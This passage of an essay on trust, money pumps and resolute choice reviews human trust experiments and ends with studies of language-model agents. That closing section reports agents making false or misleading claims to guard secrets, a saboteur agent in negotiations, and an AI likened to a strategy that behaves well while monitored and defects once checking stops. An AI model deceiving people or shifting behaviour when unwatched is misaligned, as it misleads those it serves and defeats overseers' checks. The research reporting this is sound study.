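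The smallholder who can't weigh her income against feeding her neighbours could make the same mistake. Suppose she agrees on Monday that a reliable driver will sell her crop on Friday. If she cancels, she must pay a fee, and some of the vegetables will have spoiled. Compared with her usual sales, the outcomes are:

| | Income | Feeding people |
|---|---|---|
| **Never agree** | 0 | 0 |
| **Agree and let him sell** | +3 | −1 |
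| **Agree and then cancel** | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If her admissible weights on income range from 0.1 to 0.9, she has no preference between never agreeing and letting him sell, so she may agree. On Friday she has no preference between letting him sell and cancelling, so she may cancel. If she does both, she ends up worse off on both goals than if she had never agreed.

This couldn't happen if she had a single weight w. If she agreed because letting him sell was at least as good as her usual sales, then 4w − 1 would be at least zero. On Friday, letting him sell would then beat cancelling by 4w − 0.5, which would be at least 0.5.

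### The money-pump argument

Philosophers use cases like this to argue that some patterns of preference are irrational. A *money pump* is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something she could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with an academic who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. But he prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one, because each time the higher post is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. A dean charges him $20 for each change, so after three changes he has his original offer and $60 less.

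He can avoid this if he knows about all the offers in advance. He can foresee that once he is an associate professor, he will pay to become a full professor again. Since he prefers the assistant professorship to that result, he will pay once and then stop. Gustafsson describes other money pumps that exploit cyclic preferences like these even in agents with foresight.

Reasoning by dominance can produce such a cycle. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man attached to an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so moving up makes him richer and seems no less comfortable. Yet by the end he is in such pain that he would give up all his money to return to the start. Similarly, a lender who extends a friend's credit by a trivial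 amount each week could end up lending more than she would ever have agreed to lend at once.

Gustafsson also uses money pumps against incomplete preferences. His example has the same structure as the smallholder's, and he concedes that it is a poor way to exploit someone, because nothing forces her to cancel. But he assumes that an irrational series of choices must include at least one irrational choice. Cancelling on Friday isn't irrational for the smallholder, because she doesn't prefer letting the driver sell, and the loss of her usual sales is by then a sunk cost. The irrational choice must be agreeing on Monday. Gustafsson adds that whether Monday's choice is rational can't depend on what she actually does on Friday, so she shouldn't agree even if she would let the driver sell.

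This precaution would be restrictive for someone deciding whether to trust, because she would have to refuse any agreement that she could later back out of at a loss, unless she preferred going through with it to backing out. The smallholder would turn down a sale even though she considers it no worse than her usual ones.

### Keeping to an earlier choice

A less restrictive rule, called the *Caprice Rule* in recent discussions of artificial agents, is never to choose an option that is worse than one already given up. It lets the smallholder agree on Monday but forbids her to cancel on Friday, because cancelling is worse than the usual sales she gave up. In her case, the rule never requires her to act against a preference. If she preferred cancelling to letting the driver sell, she would also prefer her usual sales to letting him sell, and she would not have agreed.

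Gustafsson's sunk-cost objection applies to this rule, because the rule makes Friday's choice depend on an option that no longer exists. But Gustafsson wants the agent to be guided only by her preference between the remaining options, and she has none, so by her own standards she loses nothing by using the past to decide between them.

The simpler policy of accepting only offers she prefers to what she has would also prevent the loss, but it could make her miss a gain. Suppose the driver lets anyone who has agreed to a sale switch to a free advertisement for their own gate, which would serve both of the smallholder's goals better than her usual sales do. Under the simpler policy she would never get the advertisement, because she doesn't prefer the driver's sale to her usual ones. To allow for this, the Caprice Rule has to compare whole plans and exclude any plan that is worse than another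 available one. She must then know, or at least estimate, what offers will come later. Comparing plans also helps if the driver's van breaks down and every remaining option is worse than the one she gave up, because the simple version of the rule would forbid them all.

The rule doesn't ensure a good balance between goals. If the woman with the builder has refused to pay in advance, the rule forbids her to keep the key, because she would then score 1 on each goal, which is worse than the 3 on each that she gave up. She must give him a key, which leaves her with the highest possible score for money (5), the goal that settled her first decision, and the lowest for privacy (0).

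The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a more demanding approach called *resolute choice*. The agent adopts the best plan at the start and carries it out even if she would later prefer something else. The woman could resolve on Monday to trust the builder twice, and then hand over a key on Friday even though she is thinking only about privacy that day.

Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* explains why someone might keep such a resolution, using the example of Irene, who plans to diet but expects to give up. She could ask her dentist to wire her jaw shut. Her scores when she makes the plan and when she has to carry it out are:

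| | When planning | When dieting |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep to the diet** | 5 | 3 |
| **Have her jaw wired shut** | 4 | 1 |
| **Abandon the diet** | 1 | 5 |

If Irene expects to abandon the diet, she will have her jaw wired, because 4 is better than 1. Keeping to the diet without the wire is better for her at both times, so she has a reason to be someone who keeps resolutions. Piper suggests that gratitude and relief at escaping the wire can motivate her to keep this one.

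Once it is too late to wire her jaw, Irene has a reason to abandon the diet, because abandoning it scores 5 and keeping to it scores 3. Parfit raised the same objection against Gauthier's claim that it is rational to act on a beneficial disposition after the benefit has arrived. If gratitude lowers the score for abandoning the diet by more than 2, Irene prefers to keep to it and needs no special resolve. If gratitude lowers the score by less than 2, she has to act against her present preference. The sunk-cost objection is therefore stronger here than against the smallholder, who had no preference to overrule.

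Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, interprets resolute choice as cooperation between the successive selves of one decision maker. Resolute choice makes planning harder because a common method, finding the best final choice first and then working backwards, fails if the right final choice depends on an earlier plan. Jaffray proposes versions of resolute choice that prevent money pumps and dominated plans while remaining practical to compute.

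An agent can also arrange an outside commitment, as Irene would by having her jaw wired. The smallholder could agree to a larger cancellation penalty. At the weight least favourable to the sale, 0.1 on income, letting the driver sell totals −0.6 and cancelling totals −0.5. If cancelling scored −0.7 on each goal instead of −0.5, letting him sell would be better under every admissible weight. She would no longer need a rule or a resolution, but she would lose more if she discovered a good reason to cancel.

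### Why partners find such an agent hard to rely on

An agent whose ruling goal changes is also hard for others to predict. Suppose the driver gains 2 if the smallholder lets him sell, and loses 1 if she cancels after he has turned down other work. By Coleman's rule, he should rely on her only if the chance that she lets him sell is above one third. Suppose also that each time she decides, she is equally likely to consider only income and go ahead, or to consider only feeding people and cancel. If she has one decision left, the chance is one half, so he should rely on her. But if she must confirm on Wednesday and decide again on Friday, and the two decisions are independent, the chance that she goes ahead both times is only one quarter, so he should refuse.

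She can therefore lose the sale even if she never cancels one. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that if players can opt out of a prisoner's dilemma for a payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation, a rational player takes part only if she expects the other to cooperate. A partner who is always selfish may be easier to deal with than one whose goals change. If the driver knew that the smallholder cared only about income, he could rule out her cancelling, because letting him sell pays her more. When her goal changes, he can't rule out either choice.

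Partners may not notice the problem at first. The encyclopedia describes experiments by Orbell and Dawes in which people could decline to play a prisoner's dilemma. Those who expected the other player to cooperate seemed to base that expectation on their own tendency to cooperate rather than on insight into the other player's character. A reliable driver might likewise assume the smallholder is as reliable as he is.

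An agent with several goals can still be predictable. If the smallholder gave income a fixed weight that the driver knew, he could work out what she would do. He could also predict her if the goal controlling her choices changed in a regular pattern, but such a pattern gives a partner some power over the agent. The builder, for example, could ask for a key on Monday, when the woman considers only money, and for advance payment on Friday, when she considers only privacy. Agreeing would strictly dominate each time, and she would score 3 on each goal. With an honest builder, she does better than she would by herself, but a dishonest one could use the same timing to get both her money and her key.

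### What each remedy costs

For the woman with the builder, the remedies lead to different results. The table assumes that a binding contract costs her 0.5 in money:

| Remedy | Money, privacy | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|
| **Weighing both goals each time** | 3, 3 | She needs an exchange rate, and gets this result only if money's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| **Caprice Rule, after refusing to pay in advance** | 5, 0 | She must give up her privacy because of Monday's decision |
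| **Resolute choice** | 3, 3 | On Friday she must act against the only goal she is considering |
| **Contract covering both decisions** | 2.5, 3 | She pays for the contract and can't easily change her mind |

Resolute choice scores best without requiring an exchange rate, but she may be unable to carry it out. The contract is slightly worse on money but doesn't depend on her state of mind on Friday.

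The comparison is different for the smallholder. She gives up very little by following the Caprice Rule, because it only settles choices that her preferences leave open. But the driver will rely on her only if he knows that she follows it, and he may have no way to check. By contrast, he can read a cancellation penalty in the agreement. If she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that she will have good reason to cancel, raising the penalty from 0.5 to 0.7 reduces her expected result on each goal by only 0.01.

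## How people and artificial agents choose in these situations

In experiments, many people trust or cooperate even when refusing would earn them more money, in some cases no matter what the other party does. They may have made a mistake about how to earn the most, or they may have reasoned well but cared about something besides money too. Researchers can't tell which from a single choice. They learn more by changing one feature of the decision, such as what the player knows or who decides the outcome, and checking whether people respond as they would if they had the supposed goal.

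### Cooperating without knowing the other player's move

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, tested whether people follow the sure-thing principle in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Participants played a series of games without learning the results. In some games they knew that the other player had defected, in some they knew that he had cooperated, and in the rest they didn't know his choice. *Manipulating decision making of typical agents* (2014) gives the rates of cooperation:

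| What the player knew | Cooperated |
|---|---|
| **The other player had defected** | 3% |
| **The other player had cooperated** | 16% |
| **Nothing about the other player's choice** | 37% |

These figures imply that some people broke the principle, assuming that their preferences stayed the same from game to game. If 97 per cent defect after learning of a defection and 84 per cent after learning of cooperation, at least 81 per cent would defect in both cases. Only 63 per cent defected without any news, so at least 18 per cent cooperated when they learned nothing but would have defected whatever they learned.

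The usual analysis treats the first two rates as the probabilities that an uninformed player defects, given what she expects the other player to do. *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (2026) objects that this assumes she is already certain of his move. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 18 per cent, because the sure-thing principle applies to people who are unsure. The result doesn't always recur, which is a better reason for caution. *Introducing Quantum-Like Influence Diagrams for Violations of the Sure Thing Principle* (2018) lists several experiments with the same three conditions, some of which found no violation.

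Concern for the other player doesn't explain the pattern. In one of Shafir and Tversky's payoff tables, two cooperators got 75 points each, while a lone cooperator got 25 and the defector got 85. A player who cooperated with a cooperator therefore gave up 10 points to get him 50 more, which was worthwhile if she valued his points more than a fifth as much as her own. Few people cooperated when they knew the other player had. A reciprocator of the kind Rabin describes should cooperate most readily after learning that the other player has cooperated, but people cooperated more when they didn't know the other player's choice.

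No goal that concerns only what the two players do and receive can explain why someone would defect when she knows the other player's choice, whatever it is, but cooperate when she doesn't know it. If she had such a goal, defecting would dominate by her own standards. The explanation has to involve how she reasons, or a goal that depends on what she knows, such as wanting to give people the benefit of the doubt until they have chosen.

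Shafir and Tversky think people who face an uncertain outcome often make the mistake of not considering each possibility separately, so they never notice that they would defect in both cases. Shafir and Tversky explain choices in Newcomb's problem the same way.

But an evidential decision theorist would behave like this on purpose. She cooperates if she thinks the two players are likely enough to choose alike. Once she knows the other player's move, her own choice is no longer evidence about it, so she defects whatever that move was. Some people may reason along these lines. In *Heuristic Trust*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2025) describe *social projection*, in which people predict what others will do by asking what they would do themselves. This works better than guessing, because most people resemble most others. They report that people who project more strongly expect more cooperation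 and cooperate more themselves, even when cooperating isn't dominant.

Some mistakes are hard to explain by any other goal a person might have. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer that they knew would cooperate until they defected and then always defect. Participants had no human opponent to care about and no strategy to guess. The best reply is to cooperate throughout if another round is likely enough, and to defect throughout if it isn't. Only 1 to 3 per cent of participants chose exactly as the theory predicts in every game, and 3 to 8 per cent did so at least 95 per cent of the time.

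The result shows that people depart from the best policy even when they have little reason to pursue anything but money. But that policy is a demanding standard, and a repeated game is harder to work out than a game played once, so it doesn't follow that cooperating once with a stranger is a mistake.

### Trusting a stranger with money

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced the investor's game in 1995, with anonymous strangers who would interact only once. Investors still sent money, and on average they also did so in the 162 replications that Johnson and Mislin analysed in 2011.

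*Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, reviews evidence that expecting trustees to be honest doesn't fully explain why investors trust them. In two studies, participants could keep $5 or give it to a stranger, who would then have $20 and could either return $10 or keep everything. Participants estimated the chance that the stranger would return the $10. They also stated the lowest chance of winning at which they would bet $5 to win $10 in a lottery.

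| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Average estimate that the stranger would return money** | 45% | 59% |
| **Average chance they required in the lottery** | 62% | 75% |
| **Participants whose estimate met their own requirement** | 30% | 30% |
| **Participants who trusted** | 64% | 56% |
| **Strangers who returned money** | 79% | 90% |

At least 34 per cent of participants in the first study and 26 per cent in the second trusted at odds they would have refused in a lottery. Trusting was profitable, earning $7.90 on average in the first study, because strangers were much more honest than participants expected. But that can't be why they trusted, since they didn't know how honest strangers would be.

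Dunning and colleagues think people trust mainly because withholding trust would insult the other person by questioning their character. To test this, they compared a partner who chose whether to return money with one who had to flip a coin. 67 per cent of participants handed over their $5 when the partner chose, but 44 per cent did when the coin decided, even though the coin offered slightly better odds than they expected from a person. Participants also thought it less rude to keep the $5 when a coin would decide.

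Other goals explain the results less well. People trusted just as often when nobody could find out what they had done, so they weren't trying to impress anyone. They also didn't seem to want the stranger to have more money, since they were no more willing to make a bet when winning it would also pay another person $10. Generosity in the *dictator game*, where one person decides how much money to give another, doesn't predict trust either.

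The figures give a rough idea of how much avoiding an insult would have to matter. Suppose ending up with $10 has a value of 1 and ending up with nothing has a value of 0. A person who needs a 62 per cent chance of winning before she will bet $5 values keeping the $5 at 0.62. If she thinks the stranger has a 45 per cent chance of being honest, the chance of ending up with $10 by trusting him is worth only 0.45 to her. She should still trust him if avoiding the insult is worth more than the difference, 0.17. The averages from the second study give a difference of 0.16.

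Trusting would *dominate* only if avoiding the insult were worth more than 0.62, enough to make up for the loss even when the stranger kept everything. Dunning and colleagues find that people trust more when they expect the stranger to be honest. If avoiding the insult were worth that much to most people, their expectations would make no difference to whether they trusted. A moderate wish to avoid giving offence therefore fits these results better than a dominant reason to trust.

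The wish to avoid insulting a partner needn't be context-dependent as defined earlier. A person may care equally about this in both versions of the experiment, even though she can insult her partner only in the version where he makes his own choice. But she may not count the wish among her goals. In an earlier study by Dunning and his colleagues, 41 per cent of those who trusted said they didn't want to or had mixed feelings, while only 18 per cent said they shouldn't or had mixed feelings about whether they should. Dunning and colleagues therefore call trust an obligation instead of a preference, which is close to what Sen called commitment.

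Krueger and colleagues doubt that trusting people is a general social norm. They argue that others could easily exploit anyone who always followed such a norm, and that bystanders don't punish people who withhold trust, as they would if the norm existed. This is a good objection to a rule that requires people to trust everyone, but a weaker one to a rule against insulting people, which someone might follow to avoid guilt. Krueger and colleagues accept that people see trustors as more moral, and they leave open whether this leads anyone to trust too much.

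In 2004, Bohnet and Zeckhauser found that people demand better odds before relying on a person than before taking a similar gamble on chance, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. The usual explanation is *betrayal aversion*, meaning that losing money to someone's dishonesty feels worse than losing it to bad luck.

Both findings could be true. Wanting to avoid an insult makes trusting more attractive whether or not the trustee is honest, while betrayal aversion makes it less attractive only if the trustee is dishonest. People who state the odds they require may be thinking about betrayal, whereas people who must accept or refuse a particular partner may be thinking about the insult. Dunning and colleagues report that participants expect to feel betrayed if they lose their money, but that how betrayed they expect to feel doesn't predict whether they trust. If betrayal aversion does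 matter, a dominance argument is harder to find, and insurance that replaces only the lost money won't be enough.

Changing how a game is presented can also change what people do. Dunning and colleagues gave students two games with the same payoffs, with 121 students in the first study and 97 in the second. Each player got $5 if the student withheld, and $10 if she trusted and her partner cooperated. If she trusted and he didn't, she got nothing and he got $15. In the trust game, the partner responded to her choice, while in the version modelled on the prisoner's dilemma, both chose at once from a table. In the trust game, 63 per cent trusted in the first study and 56 per cent in the second, but only 31 and 36 per cent cooperated in the other game.

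Students expected somewhat less cooperation in the simultaneous game, but Dunning and colleagues found that this expectation accounted for only part of the difference. Many students didn't notice that the games were alike. Other people who read the instructions compared the trust game to helping a friend and the prisoner's dilemma to chess or gambling. This suggests that the description affects which goals people consider. However, the study doesn't test dominance. Dunning and colleagues acknowledge that the simultaneous game wasn't a true prisoner's dilemma, because a student with a cooperative partner earned more by cooperating.

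### Ignoring the trustee's temptation

A trustor without a dominant option needs to think about the trustee's payoffs, because they affect how likely he is to betray her. Evans and Krueger (2014) found in *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* that trustors neglect these payoffs.

They measure *risk* as the trustor's possible loss divided by the sum of her possible loss and gain, which is Coleman's threshold. They measure *temptation* as the share of the trustee's highest payoff that he would give up by being honest. For instance, if he could keep $40 or be honest and get $20, temptation is one half.

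In the first experiment, 57 students each played 24 games as trustor with different levels of risk and temptation. 33 of them had to move a mouse over a box to see each payoff. In 31 per cent of games, these students overlooked at least one of the two payoffs that determine temptation. They overlooked at least one of the three that determine risk in only 15 per cent. In 28 per cent of games, they didn't check what the trustee would get if they withheld trust, which suggests they didn't care much about his welfare.

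Temptation strongly affected whether trustees were honest, but had much less effect on whether students trusted them. Risk affected expected earnings somewhat more than temptation did, but students still responded more to risk after Evans and Krueger adjusted for this difference.

A second experiment, with 74 trustors whom Evans and Krueger recruited online, tested whether people fail to see that temptation matters. After playing, participants predicted how many trustees would be honest in each game. They understood that temptation made honesty less common, but underestimated by how much. When temptation rose by 0.1, the share of honest trustees fell by about 9 percentage points, but participants predicted a fall of only 5. Participants also made too little use of their own predictions. When a change in risk and a change in expected honesty had similar effects on expected earnings, the change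 in risk affected their choices more than twice as much.

Evans and Krueger conclude that people trust too much when betrayal is likely and too little when it is unlikely. This pattern is good evidence of faulty reasoning, since participants neglected information that would have helped them make money and showed little sign of using it for another purpose. Krueger and colleagues defend neglecting such information as a sensible shortcut when the two parties' interests largely coincide, as a child's and a parent's usually do, but the shortcut works poorly with a stranger who profits from betrayal.

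Krueger and colleagues also note that trusting dominates withholding when the goal is to learn how trustworthy people are. A trustor learns something about this whether the trustee honours or betrays her trust, whereas someone who withholds trust learns nothing. People who rarely trust may therefore stay too suspicious. In the basic trust table, a betrayed trustor loses 4, so the chance to learn would give her a dominance argument for trusting only if what she learned from a betrayal were worth more than 4.

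### Trust as checking less often

Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trust as reduced monitoring. On this definition, the shopkeeper trusts her assistant by not checking the till, and whether she treats him well is a separate question. They modelled populations of 100 agents that play repeated games in pairs and tend to copy strategies that earn more. The agents can use five strategies:

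- **Always cooperate** and **always defect** never check what the partner did.
- **Tit-for-tat** copies the partner's last move, so it has to check every round.
- **Trust-based cooperation** starts as tit-for-tat. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber his defections by a set margin, it cooperates and checks only occasionally. If it discovers a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat for good.
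- **Trust-based defection** cooperates until the partner would trust it, then always defects.

In most runs, games averaged 50 rounds, the margin was three, and a trusting agent checked a quarter of the time. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round, mutual defection is worth 0, and each check lowers the checker's payoff by 0.25. Two agents playing tit-for-tat then average 0.75 per round, while two trusting agents average about 0.93. An exploiter gains from about four defections on average, including the one the truster catches. If each defection is worth 1.5, the exploiter averages only about 0.17 per round over the whole game.

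Trusting still doesn't dominate. If cooperating with a defector is worth −0.5, a truster who meets an exploiter averages about −0.21, while an agent that always defects never averages less than 0. Trusting agents succeed because they meet enough cooperative partners and check each one before becoming less cautious.

The success of trust-based cooperation also depends on the game and the cost of checking. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is the most common strategy when checking has a moderate cost, and adding the two trust-based strategies to the population increases cooperation at every cost Perret and colleagues examined. When checking is very expensive, constant defection becomes the most common strategy. In the stag hunt, trusting agents are also common but don't increase cooperation, because agents that always cooperate do well without the cost of checking.

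This changes when agents sometimes defect by accident. A tit-for-tat agent retaliates against every mistake, which can end cooperation between two partners who both intend to cooperate. A trusting agent overlooks mistakes in the rounds it doesn't check, so trust then increases cooperation even in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust helps most when agents make mistakes 2 or 3 per cent of the time.

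When trusting agents checked 4 per cent of the time instead of 25 per cent, cooperation rose in the stag hunt but fell in the prisoner's dilemma. The model fixes the rate of checking in advance, and agents in it can't regain lost trust, so it can't show how much checking would evolve.

### Language-model agents

Perret and colleagues compare the exploiting strategy they study to an AI system that behaves well while its developers monitor it closely and pursues other goals once they stop. Recent experiments with language models examine whether AI agents can recognise an untrustworthy partner and what they do when their own goals conflict.

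In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate a series of 20 deals. Each deal needed four votes, and one agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each game, the agents scored how much they trusted one another. By the fifth game in the main setting, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5 per cent of assessments.

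Seeing these scores didn't significantly increase the number of deals. Every game had at least one deal that would have suited all four honest agents, who could have passed it without the saboteur, yet between 47 and 64.5 per cent of games ended without agreement. When Sarker and colleagues also told the agents how to use the scores, the agreement rate for one model, Grok-4.1-Fast, was up to 23 percentage points higher than without scores. The improvement came mainly from using the scores better. In one setting, adding the instructions to scores that agents had formed without instructions raised the agreement rate by 16.5 to 30.5 points over the scores alone.

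Some failures reflect the agents' goals, because Sarker and colleagues had told one or two honest agents in each group to hold out for good terms. Others were mistakes. Some agents rejected an acceptable deal because they expected the saboteur to reject it too and thought their vote would make no difference. They overlooked the case in which their vote would decide the result. Not all models have this problem. Even without trust scores, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in about 95 per cent of games when allowed to reason before answering.

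Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, studied agents with conflicting goals in a simulated company. The agents must divide up work for their employees. Alice and Carol have each told colleagues in private that they refuse to work with Bob because of his harassment, but one of them has to. Their agents have instructions to keep private matters private, while another agent keeps asking for reasons. Each agent has four main options, and none is best for every goal:

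| | Honest | Keeps the secret | Keeps the employee away from Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give a false or misleading reason** | No | Yes | Possibly |
| **Reveal the real reason** | Yes | No | Possibly |
| **Refuse to explain** | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| **Accept the work with Bob** | Yes | Yes | No |

Taraz and colleagues tested 140 agents from seven open-weight models, and 135 of them tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Of these, 41 made false claims, 66 misled others using only true statements, and 28 did neither. Some agents also revealed the real reason. Only 16 of the 70 teams filled all the roles. If an agent considers only how to avoid Bob, insisting on the other task is better whatever its rival does. But when both agents insist, the work is left undone, and Kavka's hungry man goes without food for the same reason.

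Without any instruction about confidentiality, 71 per cent of agents revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob. An ordinary confidentiality instruction reduced this to 29 per cent, and a strong one to 1 per cent. But the share of agents that deceived nobody also fell, from 38 per cent to about 20. Telling agents never to lie didn't reduce false claims. Many agents used deception to protect the secret when they could have kept it honestly by refusing to explain.

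In another experiment, Alice had a movable appointment that clashed with Bob's meeting, which gave her agent a convenient excuse. Her agent usually asked to move the appointment when Alice had no objection to Bob, but some models presented it as fixed when she wanted to avoid him. The appointment was equally movable in both versions, so this is good evidence that these agents were pursuing Alice's wish to avoid Bob and hadn't misunderstood her calendar.

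A fixed weight on honesty is much harder to infer. GPT-5.6 Sol used the excuse in 8 of 10 runs, although 11 of its 20 agents had made no deceptive statement in the main experiment. Stricter confidentiality instructions may explain part of the difference. The agents' reasoning is not a reliable guide either. In the main experiment, 20 agents recognised that their claim was false before making it, and 18 of them then found reasons to dismiss the doubt. Taraz and colleagues accept that one scenario can't establish how often a model would deceive people elsewhere.
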